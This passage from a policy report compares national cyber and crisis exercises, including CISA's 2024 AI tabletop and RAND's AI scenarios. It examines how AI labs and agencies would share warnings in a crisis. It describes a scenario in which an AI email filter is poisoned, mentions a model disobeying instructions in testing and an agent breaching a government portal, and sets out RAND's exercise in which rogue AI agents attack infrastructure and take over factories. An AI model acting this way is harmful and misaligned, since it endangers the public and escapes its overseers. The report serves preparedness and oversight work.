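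According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, the department had no structure for coordinating the defence of its networks and no way to work with the rest of the government, allies or private companies. National decision-making was also too slow to keep up with the attacks. Martelle describes a Marine general's memos on how hard it was to tell a crime from a hostile attack, and therefore to decide whether the police or the military should respond. A tabletop exercise might well have raised that question, but it could hardly have shown how little the department could detect, because the facilitator tells the players that an attack has begun.

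In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, intruders broke into military systems in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. The FBI traced them to two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings, including legal questions that were still unresolved. The Defense Department made its main fix that December, 18 months after the exercise, by setting up a Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* counts the task force among the command's forerunners.

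According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019), officials disagreed about how to include law enforcement, and the Navy resisted giving the task force automatic authority over the computer systems of forces on raised alert. Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the task force, but the real attack probably did as much as the exercise to settle these disagreements.

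Unannounced tests can be much smaller. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, August 2026) describes two, in which CISA's simulated attackers got initial access to a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility's staff quickly isolated the attackers, while the government organisation failed to act on security alerts. Two organisations are too few to compare the sectors, but the second test exposed a failure that a tabletop exercise would probably have missed, because the staff would probably have said that they investigate every alert.

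To test a lab's channel this way, a few trusted people at the lab and the agency could place an invented finding in the lab's monitoring queue and wait. They would need a way to stop the test quickly, because if a false warning reached the water plants in the invented case, operators might switch to manual control unnecessarily.

### Cyber Storm, a functional exercise across many sectors

Cyber Storm is the US government's main national cyber exercise, now run by CISA roughly every two years. The first, in 2006, had 500 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. The Department of Homeland Security reported afterwards that players coped well with single attacks but mostly treated them as separate events and struggled to recognise a coordinated campaign. If a lab saw an unusual login and an agency saw an unusual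 power cut, they could easily fail to connect the two in the same way.

The seventh Cyber Storm exercise took place in August 2020 (CISA, *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report*, 2021). The eighth, in March 2022, drew over 2,000 participants from about 200 organisations, according to CISA (2022). The ninth, held in April 2024, is the latest with a published report, and CISA scheduled the tenth for autumn 2026. CISA classes the ninth as a functional exercise, which fits better than HSToday's "full-scale" label for the series because the players never touched live systems.

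CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes three days of play with more than 2,200 people, including staff from 35 federal departments and agencies, over 100 companies and 11 partner countries. They played from their usual workplaces while a control group ran the exercise from CISA's headquarters. In the scenario, attackers exploited badly configured cloud services to disrupt critical infrastructure, especially food and agriculture. According to CISA's *Prepared Together*, about 100 planners worked at headquarters, and the simulation included news sites, social media and a dark web.

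Some of the faults were basic. Many participants had trouble finding the right contacts at other organisations, so some coordination never happened. Some organisations found that their main means of communication did not work during the incident and that they had no backup on record. A lab could have both faults even if its written playbook looks complete.

Rules about who could receive information caused subtler problems. Staff at some ISACs, the industry bodies that pool warnings, said that when they shared a member's sensitive information with the government, officials sometimes asked them not to share it with other members. At other times the government sent them intelligence without making clear what they could pass on. Participants also thought officials spent too long choosing labels under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes that show how widely recipients may share something,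 even though much of the material was already public or had come from private companies.

This discourages anyone who shares first. A lab that warns an agency about a flaw might find that officials then object to its warning other labs, and its lawyers would be warier the next time. Organisers can test for this by giving the lab's player a reason to tell a second lab an hour after telling the government.

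Players who reported incidents received no follow-up. Many did not know what the government would do with their reports or how it might help them, and CISA concluded that this lack of response discourages people from reporting again. The exercise itself may have caused part of the problem. CISA acknowledges that limited resources made reporting to the FBI less active than it could have been, and that some important agencies lacked the staff to help score the incident's severity. In a real incident, the agencies might have responded, or they might have been just as short of staff. To tell which is more likely, evaluators need to know how many people each agency normally has on duty and how many it assigned to the exercise.

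Employees of cloud companies joined the control group to answer customers' questions but received far fewer than the planners expected, a result that is even harder to interpret. CISA suggests that organisations are slow to contact their cloud providers, but adds that some had not discovered the intrusion when play ended and others may have been able to cope alone. An evaluator who records when each player first learned of the intrusion could at least exclude those who found out too late.

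CISA also left out reporting duties that were not yet in force, so the exercise could not show how companies would cope with them. Planners of a lab exercise in December 2026 face the same choice about whether to include the reporting duties in New York's RAISE Act.

The immediate product of Cyber Storm IX was a set of recommendations, including a single federal portal for reports, a standard process for acknowledging them, and simpler handling instructions. These are sensible, but many name only "the federal government" as responsible, so no specific agency has to carry them out.

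### GridEx, for operators and executives

Every two years, the Electricity ISAC hosts GridEx, an exercise for North America's electricity industry. The ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Utilities first play for two days from their own sites, which NERC calls distributed play, and then senior people from industry and government hold a separate tabletop exercise. APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned utilities, reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, up 48% from 2023. The tabletop took place on the 20th, the day after distributed play ended.

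Even a single region takes months to prepare for GridEx. *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) gives the schedule for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. Planning began on 29 May, almost 25 weeks before play. Participants had to submit their injects by 5 September and their contact information by 13 October. PJM scheduled a telephone test for 3 November, a test of its notification system a week later, and then two days of play from nine to five.

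The telephone test suits a training exercise, because a wrong number could waste a day for hundreds of people. But it also lets participants correct wrong numbers before play begins, and those are among the faults that a channel exercise should find. An organiser testing a lab's channel should therefore treat the first check of the contact list as part of the exercise and record every number that fails. An exercise that runs only from nine to five also cannot test whether anyone answers at night.

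GridEx has exposed different faults in successive rounds. After the 2021 exercise, NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* (2022) recommended better coordination between the electricity industry and natural gas suppliers. It also reported that the federal government's mechanisms for sharing sensitive security information were difficult to use even in normal conditions. A routine information request would have revealed that difficulty at less expense than a crisis exercise.

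In 2023 the executives concentrated on how to keep voice and data links working. The follow-up included evaluating a satellite telephone directory and planning a backup to the hotline between grid coordinators, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. The executives met again in late March 2024 to agree on the recommendations, and some companies had already begun to carry them out.

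NERC released its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, and the next exercise is due in 2027, according to APPA. In one scenario, drones threatened a nuclear plant's switchyard. Participants said government agencies gave varying guidance on which laws apply to drone detection and what equipment companies may legally use, Utility Dive reported. Federal rules also make utilities reluctant to stop a drone in flight. Operators could see the threat and call the authorities but still not know what they were allowed to do, so better communications equipment would not solve this problem.

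NERC also recommended better communication between reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid minute by minute, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which chief executives deal with the government (recommendation reprinted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*). Holding the executive tabletop a day after the operators' exercise probably makes this communication hard to test, because the executives do not have to wait for a message from a busy control room. A lab could keep its chief executive on call during a functional exercise and measure how long the security team takes to get a decision.

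Smaller organisations can use simpler versions. MRO's *GridEx VIII* describes "GridEx-in-a-Box", which has two short scenarios and a list of ready-made injects, and a tabletop package of slides with facilitator notes. A small agency that expects to receive a lab's warnings could probably run something similar.

### Banks, rivals and their supervisors

Financial exercises are a useful comparison for AI because competitors play alongside each other and the officials who supervise them. On 18 July 2013, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body, ran Quantum Dawn 2, in which more than 500 people from about 50 US financial firms, exchanges and government agencies responded to a simulated attack on the stock market. Players worked from their own offices and had to decide, among other things, whether the market should stay open. The published lessons concerned the connection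 between the technical staff who follow an attack and the business staff who make such decisions. A lab has a similar division between its security engineers and the executives who can withdraw a model.

The US Treasury's Hamilton series, which began in 2014, consists mostly of short tabletop exercises with banks and regulators. One result was Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme launched in 2015. Participating banks keep protected copies of customers' account data in a standard format, so that people can still reach their money if an attack destroys a bank's own records. The discussions showed, without a large functional exercise, that banks lacked a safeguard none of them could have built alone.

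In Britain's Waking Shark II exercise, on 12 November 2013, about 220 people from banks, market operators and the authorities, including the Bank of England and the Treasury, spent an afternoon working through a simulated three-day attack. The report, which the Bank published in February 2014, recommended that the industry consider a single body to coordinate its communications during an incident. It also reminded firms supervised by both the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority to notify both. These two had replaced a single regulator only seven months before the exercise. A lab that deals with CAISI and the NSA, or with California and New York, could similarly notify only one of the authorities it answers to. The Bank has since run larger simulations known as SIMEX, including one with 29 firms in November 2018.

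### TOPOFF, with thousands of people in the field

The US government's TOPOFF exercises, short for "top officials", practised responding to terrorist attacks with real emergency crews. TOPOFF 2, from 12 to 16 May 2003, simulated a radioactive bomb in Seattle and a plague outbreak in Chicago. It involved more than 8,000 people and cost about $16 million.

In Seattle, officials needed to know where the radioactive cloud was going. Several agencies produced predictions from different models and measurements, and the Department of Homeland Security reported that the conflicting results caused confusion. Officials received all the information, but nobody was responsible for deciding which prediction to use. The following year, the government set up a centre to issue a single federal prediction. In Chicago, hospitals and health departments relied heavily on telephones and fax machines, which could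 not handle the volume of data. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this problem, because players can say they would fax the data without having to send it.

TOPOFF 3, in April 2005, simulated a chemical attack in Connecticut and a release of plague in New Jersey, with more than 10,000 participants. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that people at every level of government misunderstood the new national response plan, including the roles of the senior federal posts it created. Members of the White House's AI task force may likewise each have a different idea of what it is for.

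### The cases compared

Organisers rarely publish what their exercises cost, so the costs below are judgements based on the number of people and days involved, except for the TOPOFF 2 figure.

| Case | Format | Cost | Preparation | Realism of the messages | Failures it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Mostly unannounced test | High, with skilled attackers and legal clearance | At least four months | Very high in the network attack | Alarms that staff miss, and nobody in charge |
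| Cyber Storm IX | Functional | High, with about 100 planners at headquarters | A cycle of about two years | High, though some agencies were short of staff | Missing contacts, unclear sharing rules, unanswered reports |
| GridEx distributed play | Functional | Moderate for each utility, high overall | Almost 25 weeks at PJM | High, but in office hours and after a telephone test | Broken links between control rooms |
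| GridEx executive tabletop | Tabletop | Low, apart from executives' time | Probably months | Low | Unclear powers and government support |
| Quantum Dawn 2 | Functional | Moderate | Probably months | Fairly high | Slow hand-over from technical to business staff |
| Hamilton series | Mostly tabletop | Low | Probably weeks or months | Low | Safeguards that the sector lacks |
| Waking Shark II | Simulation at one venue | Moderate | Probably months | Medium | Supervisors whom firms forget to notify |
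| TOPOFF 2 | Full-scale | About $16 million | More than a year | High, including messages from the field | Conflicting data and overloaded links |

The larger exercises exposed more kinds of fault, but they also had more people looking and more chances for something to go wrong. An expensive format is not always better, since the Hamilton series used one of the cheapest formats and produced one of the clearest consequences in the table.

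### Where the likeness to AI is weak

The first difference is that there are few frontier labs. More than 370 organisations played GridEx VIII, while only five labs have testing agreements with CAISI. GridEx organisers still learn a good deal about the grid if one utility declines to join, but an AI exercise without one of the leading labs leaves a large part of the information-sharing channel untested.

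Confidentiality is also harder to protect with so few players. Cyber Storm reports quote unnamed participants, but readers are unlikely to identify one among 2,200. With five labs, describing one as "a developer with a large cloud business" practically identifies it. Organisers may need to write a detailed report for each lab and publish only a short joint one, though outsiders would then have less information for judging the exercise.

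Banks know their supervisors, who can demand records and expect firms to take part in exercises. US labs deal with several agencies whose roles are still changing, and most of the arrangements are voluntary. The approach used in finance would probably work better in the European Union, where the AI Office has clear powers over the providers of the most capable models. In an American exercise, players may spend the first hour working out which agency is in charge. That delay is a useful finding if the exercise is meant to test coordination, but it ruins a measurement of how fast one agency acts.

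In an AI incident, one side may also hold almost all the evidence. When a power line fails, neighbouring utilities and the regional coordinator can often see the effects directly. But if a model behaves dangerously inside a lab, the lab holds the logs, the test results and the model, and officials may have no independent way to check a reassuring account. If the control group gave both sides the same facts, the exercise would miss the hardest part of the problem. Planners should give the detailed logs only to the lab's players and see what the officials think to ask for. Some incidents are less one-sided, since the victim of an escaped agent has logs too.

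### A rule for choosing, and the case for talking first

A reasonable rule is to choose the cheapest format in which the suspected failure could happen. A tabletop exercise is enough to test whether two organisations have different ideas about who decides, because the disagreement can come out in discussion. Testing whether a message will arrive late or lose detail on the way takes a functional exercise, in which somebody sends a real message. To test whether staff will overlook a warning, the organisers have to keep them from knowing that it is coming. In the invented case of the water plants, only an unannounced test would show whether the engineer notices the suspicious account on an ordinary Thursday night.

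The results of a tabletop exercise still need careful interpretation. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* describes an exercise in which officials and business representatives responded to an imagined four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. Participants mostly answered for their own agencies and did not coordinate, although the facilitators had invited them to. The institute suspected that the agencies had no working relationships or shared procedures, but it thought participants might also just have been keeping to their assigned roles. Participants were also unsure whether the results of an investigation should go through the Attorney-General's Chambers. This second finding is more reliable because anyone can check afterwards whether a rule exists.

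Holding a tabletop exercise before a functional one can save staff time. Suppose 12 people spend four hours at a tabletop exercise, for a total of 48 staff hours. A functional exercise with 40 players and ten controllers and evaluators, over two eight-hour days, takes 800 staff hours before counting preparation. If the warning stalls in the first hour of the functional exercise because nobody knows which agency to call, participants will learn very little about the later steps in most of those 800 hours. CISA held three tabletop exercises and three seminars during the Cyber Storm IX cycle, partly to prepare participants for the main event.

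People who have just discussed a problem will handle it unusually well, so a functional exercise two weeks later, with the same players and a similar plot, may mostly measure their memory of the tabletop exercise. Organisers can reduce this effect by inviting managers, lawyers and the people who wrote the playbook to the tabletop exercise, and testing the shift staff in the functional exercise with a different scenario. The shift staff then know only what the managers have written down or taught them, as they would in a real emergency.

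A small unannounced test should come before the tabletop exercise. With permission from senior people at both organisations, someone at the lab follows the playbook at two in the morning and tries to reach the agency with a message clearly marked as an exercise. This costs almost nothing and gives the first realistic indication of whether anyone answers. It has to happen before the invitations go out, because people who know an exercise is coming tend to check their telephone lists.

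## The 2024 US exercises with AI companies and the playbook they fed

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 specialists from technology companies and US agencies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated attack on an AI system. CISA ran the session and called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. It is still the best-documented exercise on how AI companies and a government would share information in a crisis, and CISA used it to prepare a playbook on the same subject.

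CISA ran the exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry for planning against and responding to cyberattacks. The FBI, the NSA and the Defense and Justice departments were among the agencies that took part, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. Fifteen companies also took part, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. CISA's announcement names 13 of them, and OpenAI is the only one whose main business was developing frontier models. The others include large companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and smaller ones such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, which sold security for AI systems. Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Any lessons from the exercise therefore apply better to established technology and security companies than to frontier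 labs.

The aims were exploratory. Clayton Romans, a senior JCDC official, told CyberScoop that part of the task was getting companies new to the field to agree on vocabulary with those CISA had worked with for years. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives, including exploring "information sharing opportunities" and examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident. None of them specifies who must tell whom, or how fast, so they set no standard that a participant could fail to meet. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but nobody can cite the exercise as evidence that the information-sharing channel works.

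Romans did say that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact in the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in the government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

### Three modules and a late arrival

CISA kept the scenario confidential at the time and later published it. It has three modules, and the situation gets worse in each.

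The first module begins with an alert about phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant harmful software. Security teams see such alerts constantly, and few would call the government about one. In the second module, the players learn that someone has poisoned the AI filter that should catch these emails, corrupting the data it learns from so that it makes the mistakes an attacker wants. The first alert now looks more serious, because the firm can no longer trust the filter to show how many malicious emails got through. In the third module, a counterfeit AI model leaks data. The players then discuss what the firm would share, with whom and when.

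The gradual build-up is useful because it gives the firm several chances to share information. A player who would wait for the leak before calling anyone has kept quiet about the poisoned filter, which other companies may also be using. A facilitator who asks about sharing after every module can learn at what point each company would share information, which a single question at the end would not show.

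The build-up also makes the incident much easier to understand than a real one. The facilitator tells the players that the filter is poisoned, although in practice a security team might take weeks to suspect it. The players also do not have to work out that the three events are connected, which the first Cyber Storm players found hard. The exercise could therefore show little about detection, the first of the eight steps in the chain.

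The most original part of the design was that government players joined only for the third module, having heard nothing of the first two, so the industry players had to brief them from scratch. This recreated the conditions of a real incident, in which the company would have evidence that the government lacks. In an ordinary tabletop exercise, the facilitator reads the scenario to everyone, so officials learn about the poisoned filter as soon as the company does, and the company's players never find out whether they can explain it well.

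The company's players might describe the leak in detail but mention the poisoned filter only in passing, because by then it seems familiar to them. The officials might then reasonably treat the case as a theft of data from one company and never think to warn the filter's other users. An evaluator with the scenario could list the facts from the first two modules and check which ones reach the officials. This setup requires only a second room and some patience from the government's players.

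The exercise is a better test of how companies brief officials than of whether they would choose to. The organisers decided when the officials came in, so no company had to decide at the end of the first module whether to call them. The officials were also attentive, knew that something serious had happened and could ask questions face to face. In the invented case of the water plants, by contrast, the agency's clerk has only one unexpected email. A stricter version would keep the officials out until a company player asks for them by name, and would end without them if nobody does.

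### What counted as an AI incident

The exercise and the playbook adapted the usual definition of a cyber incident, defining an AI incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. Romans summarised this to CyberScoop as a case where either the AI system or another system that an AI created is in jeopardy.

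This covers everything in the scenario. It fits much less well with what governments have since wanted to hear from frontier labs.

| Event | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Someone poisons a company's email filter | Yes, because the AI system's integrity has suffered |
| A thief copies a lab's unreleased model | Yes, because the model was confidential |
| An intruder with a stolen account uses a model to find a flaw in water-plant software | Probably, but only because of the stolen account |
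| A paying customer does the same | Probably not, because the AI system is working normally |
| A lab's own tests show that a model can help design a pathogen | No, because nothing has happened to any system |
| A model disobeys its instructions during a test but breaks into nothing | No, because there is no security breach |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Australian Medicare portal | Unclear, because the victim was an ordinary website |

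The third and fourth events are equally dangerous for the water plants, but the definition separates them by how the user got the account. The flaw could still reach CISA as an ordinary software vulnerability. However, the report would have no obvious place for the more important news, that a model on general sale can find such flaws. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview was of this kind.

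CISA deliberately excluded "AI safety topics", including risks to human life, health, property and the environment, from the playbook's scope, leaving organisations to handle them under their own procedures (*AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet*, 2025). A cyber agency has good reasons to do this. Its staff know about intrusions but not pathogens, and a wider scope would have invited companies to send material that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might not protect.

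The drawback is that lab staff have to decide early, with few facts, whether an event is a safety or a security matter. An attack on water plants is both a cyberattack and a risk to human life. A scenario that began with an odd result in a lab's own tests, with no intruder and no stolen data, would show whether staff look for someone else to tell or conclude that there is nobody.

### Lucas's objection

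In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the JCDC exercise, participant Joseph Lucas praised the way CISA ran it and wanted more like it, but argued that "information sharing" is "too broad of a problem" because it covers many kinds of information, situations, and pairs of sender and recipient. He would start by asking what information a particular organisation lacks and what would make another willing to supply it. He suspected that channels already exist and that companies stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits.

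Second, Lucas had trouble imagining one protocol for speaking to all the participants at once, because they differ so much. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions and powers, and a company may be happy to tell one of them something it would keep from the other. Companies differ as much, and a broad group can include a firm's customers, competitors and suppliers. He suggested much more specific rules for who receives which information and what the sender removes first. He also doubted that an AI incident differs much from any other cyber incident.

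The scenario's questions partly address Lucas's objection. They concern one firm and one sequence of events, so a player does not have to discuss sharing in general, and they include the particulars Lucas wanted, "with whom" and "when". His objection applies more strongly to the series' objectives, which could fit almost any conversation between a company and an agency.

But the questions don't cover why a company might withhold information. A player asked "what would you share?" in front of the FBI, the Justice Department and several competitors will probably give a cooperative answer, without having to say that the lawyers would forbid it or that a rival would use the news to win a customer. The questions also focus on the sender, so they don't establish what the recipient needs. CISA might want only a way for other companies to recognise the counterfeit model, while the firm prepares a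 long account of its own losses.

Narrower questions could bring these problems out with the same plot. The versions below are invented.

| Question in the scenario | A narrower version | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What would you share? | CISA wants a copy of the counterfeit model so that others can check for it, but the copy may contain your customers' data. Do you send it? | Whether privacy worries hold back the one item others need |
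| With whom? | A competitor uses the same email filter. Do you warn it yourself, ask CISA to, or wait? | Whether rivalry stops a warning |
| When? | You are fairly sure that the filter is poisoned, and proof will take two days. Whom do you call today? | Whether staff wait for certainty |

Each company should answer these in private before the group discusses them, because comparing the two answers may give the most interesting result.

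Lucas conceded that the collaborative had to start somewhere, and breadth probably suited the first meeting of people who had never dealt with one another. The plot also partly resolves his doubt about whether AI incidents are special. Existing procedures can handle the phishing alert, and the counterfeit model resembles counterfeit software that security teams already know. The poisoned filter is the most distinctive part, because repairing it may mean finding the corrupted data and retraining the model. An organiser short of time could spend most of the four hours on it.

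### The second exercise and the playbook

According to the scenario document for the June exercise, a second exercise would validate the playbook. That exercise took place in September 2024 and simulated an incident in the financial sector, according to the playbook. Scale, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models, hosted it at its San Francisco headquarters and reported more than 90 participants from government, finance, technology and AI companies. CISA had wanted to bring in organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure, and describes the event as a test of a draft playbook with those organisations and AI companies.

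This probably does not amount to validation. Scale, the host, describes conversations and brainstorming about best practices, which sounds more like a workshop than a test, although its promotional post is weak evidence either way. CISA's page for the series offers the June scenario for download, but not the September one, and includes no findings from either event. Outsiders cannot tell whether the players used the draft to make decisions, where it fell short, or what CISA changed afterwards. It is fair to conclude only that CISA tried the draft out on some of its intended users.

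The final version appeared on 14 January 2025 as the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. During 2024, CISA had called it the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. The new title suits the contents, which cover the routine exchange of trends and assessments as well as incidents, but only within cybersecurity.

Without published findings, nobody can trace any particular line of the playbook to a specific discussion. But its main parts correspond to the scenario's three questions. A checklist covers what to share, a set of routes covers whom to send it to, and the instruction to share "early and often" covers when. Handling labels control how widely recipients can share the information.

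The checklist has about 60 items in nine groups, and CISA prints it as a tear-off sheet. It would have helped the players in June. For the phishing emails, it covers internet addresses, times and the method of detection. For the poisoned filter, it covers what is known about the training data and whether the firm has restored an earlier version of the model. For the counterfeit model, it covers the name, version and source, and which outside systems the model could have reached. Senders also state how confident they are, so a company need not wait for proof, and CISA welcomes incomplete reports.

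A lab reporting a dangerous capability would leave most of the checklist blank, because there is no attacker, victim or stolen data to describe. Even for a cyberattack, the checklist covers how severe the harm is but not what the recipient should do or by when. In the invented case, an engineer could complete all 60 items without mentioning the most important fact, which is that the water plants change shift at six in the morning.

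Companies can email the JCDC or report an incident or a vulnerability through CISA's encrypted web form. Partners who use the form should also email a JCDC representative. The playbook directs unpublished methods for exploiting a flaw to a separate page for vulnerabilities, because they are too sensitive for ordinary email. CISA has a public telephone line, but the tear-off sheet includes no number, so an engineer who follows the sheet at 2:30 in the morning will write to a shared mailbox, much as the engineer in the invented case did.

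When CISA receives a report, it sorts and checks it, removes names, adds what it knows from elsewhere and decides on a response, such as notifying victims or publishing a warning. The sender's label under the Traffic Light Protocol determines how widely CISA can share the information. Red restricts it to the people who received it, amber lets them share it with those in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, green allows sharing with the wider community, and clear sets no limit. If a cautious engineer marked the warning red, CISA could not alert the water plants until someone got permission to change the label.

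The fact sheet also lists the legal protections of the 2015 Act, including a ban on using the shared information in regulatory enforcement, which should matter to a lab's lawyers. It leaves unclear whether emailing the JCDC's mailbox counts as using the DHS process required for the liability shield, and it includes no warning that the law could expire.

### What happened to the playbook after January 2025

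CISA promised periodic updates and asked its partners to build the playbook into their own procedures and send feedback. There is no public sign that it has revised the document, exercised the final version or used it in an incident. The web page for the exercise series still lists two exercises and describes the playbook as forthcoming. The playbook may have been used without public notice, since companies share this kind of information in confidence, but most of the people who would have kept it current have left.

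Lisa Einstein, CISA's first chief AI officer, resigned in February 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). Her team had been about to hire around five people when layoffs and a federal hiring freeze stopped the hiring. CISA replied that it still had experts across the agency working on AI. In May 2026, Axios reported that nobody had replaced her and that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025.

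In July 2025, DHS failed to renew a contract in time, and the number of contractors one firm supplied to the JCDC fell from more than 100 to ten. The unit had few federal employees. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and helped maintain relations with other agencies. Someone has to do this work for a report sent to the JCDC's mailbox to reach the FBI or a water company.

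These departures probably undid the clearest benefit of the June exercise. Romans had valued it for showing people whom to call, but in May 2026 an industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence. The source added that the remaining staff seemed to lack the authority they once had to work with industry or coordinate with other agencies. A contact list from a tabletop exercise goes out of date when staff leave, so it needs checking after every round of cuts.

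Claude Mythos Preview was the closest thing to a real test of the playbook. CISA did not get access to the model at first, although other agencies did, and Axios' sources said CISA had little influence on the response. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early calls with technology companies, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led them. The Axios article does not mention the playbook, which by its own definition would not have applied.

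CISA may recover some of its role, since Andersen told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for essential posts. Some experts, though, doubted its effectiveness even before the cuts. Organisers can still use the scenario and the checklist whatever happens to the agency. The late arrival of the government's players is also worth copying, with one of the newer US channels replacing the JCDC if the lab would now turn to that channel instead. Anyone whose procedures still list the JCDC's address should check that someone there replies before relying on it.

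## AI crisis exercises with senior officials and inside the labs

CISA's 2024 exercises brought companies and officials together to discuss a security breach. Several of the AI exercises held since then have instead rehearsed a meeting of ministers or presidential advisers responding to a far larger disaster. These sessions help show what senior officials want to know in an AI crisis, but they provide much less evidence on whether a lab could get them the answers in time.

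RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, runs a series of such exercises called Infinite Potential. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Girven, and the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Most of the scenarios lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A session takes two hours and the players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different people.

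### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, is the most useful scenario for learning about information sharing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and had to recommend to the president how to respond. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

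In the first of two turns, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown. An expert briefed the players in each turn and answered their questions, while a notetaker recorded what they argued about and what they wished they had.

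According to the report's table of participants, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government staff or principals, including former deputy secretaries. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The mix varied between runs. The fourth run had 11 government players and no analysts, while the third had one government player and 11 analysts. A need that came up in all four runs therefore has better support than one that came up in a single run, because the group of government players raised it as well as the groups that included analysts.

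Attribution came up in all four. Players who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

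The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A late warning may therefore do harm beyond the lost time, because officials may take drastic action while they wait for it.

A lab could help with attribution even if its own model had nothing to do with the attack. If every leading lab checked its records and found no sign of its own agents, officials would have a better idea of where to look. But a lab that finds nothing has no incident to report, so the reporting laws would not require it to tell the government. Someone in government would have to ask each lab, and one slow reply would leave the check incomplete. If five labs each independently had an 80% chance of answering within six hours, the chance of all five answering in time would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be about 77%.

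The players wanted the government to be able to study an unfamiliar AI model quickly, judge the threat and help trace an attack to its source. They were unsure how to arrange this. Some suggested a government team, and others suggested a rapid partnership with the labs, which have much of the expertise. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND study, also recommends expanding government AI expertise and access. CAISI's testing agreements with five labs provide part of what the players wanted, but the centre would need to be able to start work in the middle of a crisis.

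Even a well-staffed government team would have depended on private companies for its evidence. Smith and colleagues report that the government would have limited means of monitoring the agents and would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks. To shut down only the dangerous machines, it would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are abroad. When the players tried to decide what infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list includes water but doesn't specify which pumping station to take offline. The agency in the invented case has much the same problem, since it knows where the water plants are but not which of them run the flawed software.

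In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government could not trust its usual channels. This observation comes from a single run, but it applies to any lab whose playbook relies on email and a telephone number. If the incident affects the network that carries the warning, the lab needs another way to reach the agency and some way to prove that the message is genuine.

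At the start of the second turn, the players learned from a reliable briefing that rogue agents were responsible, which was the most important fact in the exercise. The exercise therefore skips the period when an information channel would matter most. In a real crisis, somebody would have spent that week finding the evidence, getting permission to release it and persuading sceptical officials.

### A company's claim and an engineered virus

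Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, does include a message from an AI company. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of it in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

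The players had to judge whether the technical claims were true. The company's claim was hard to judge because it came with a request, and officials might reasonably wonder whether the company had described its model in the way most likely to win support. Yet ignoring a true claim could be a serious mistake. The players wanted the government to understand frontier AI well enough to assess such claims and to have a standing framework for dealing with the companies. They also discussed giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

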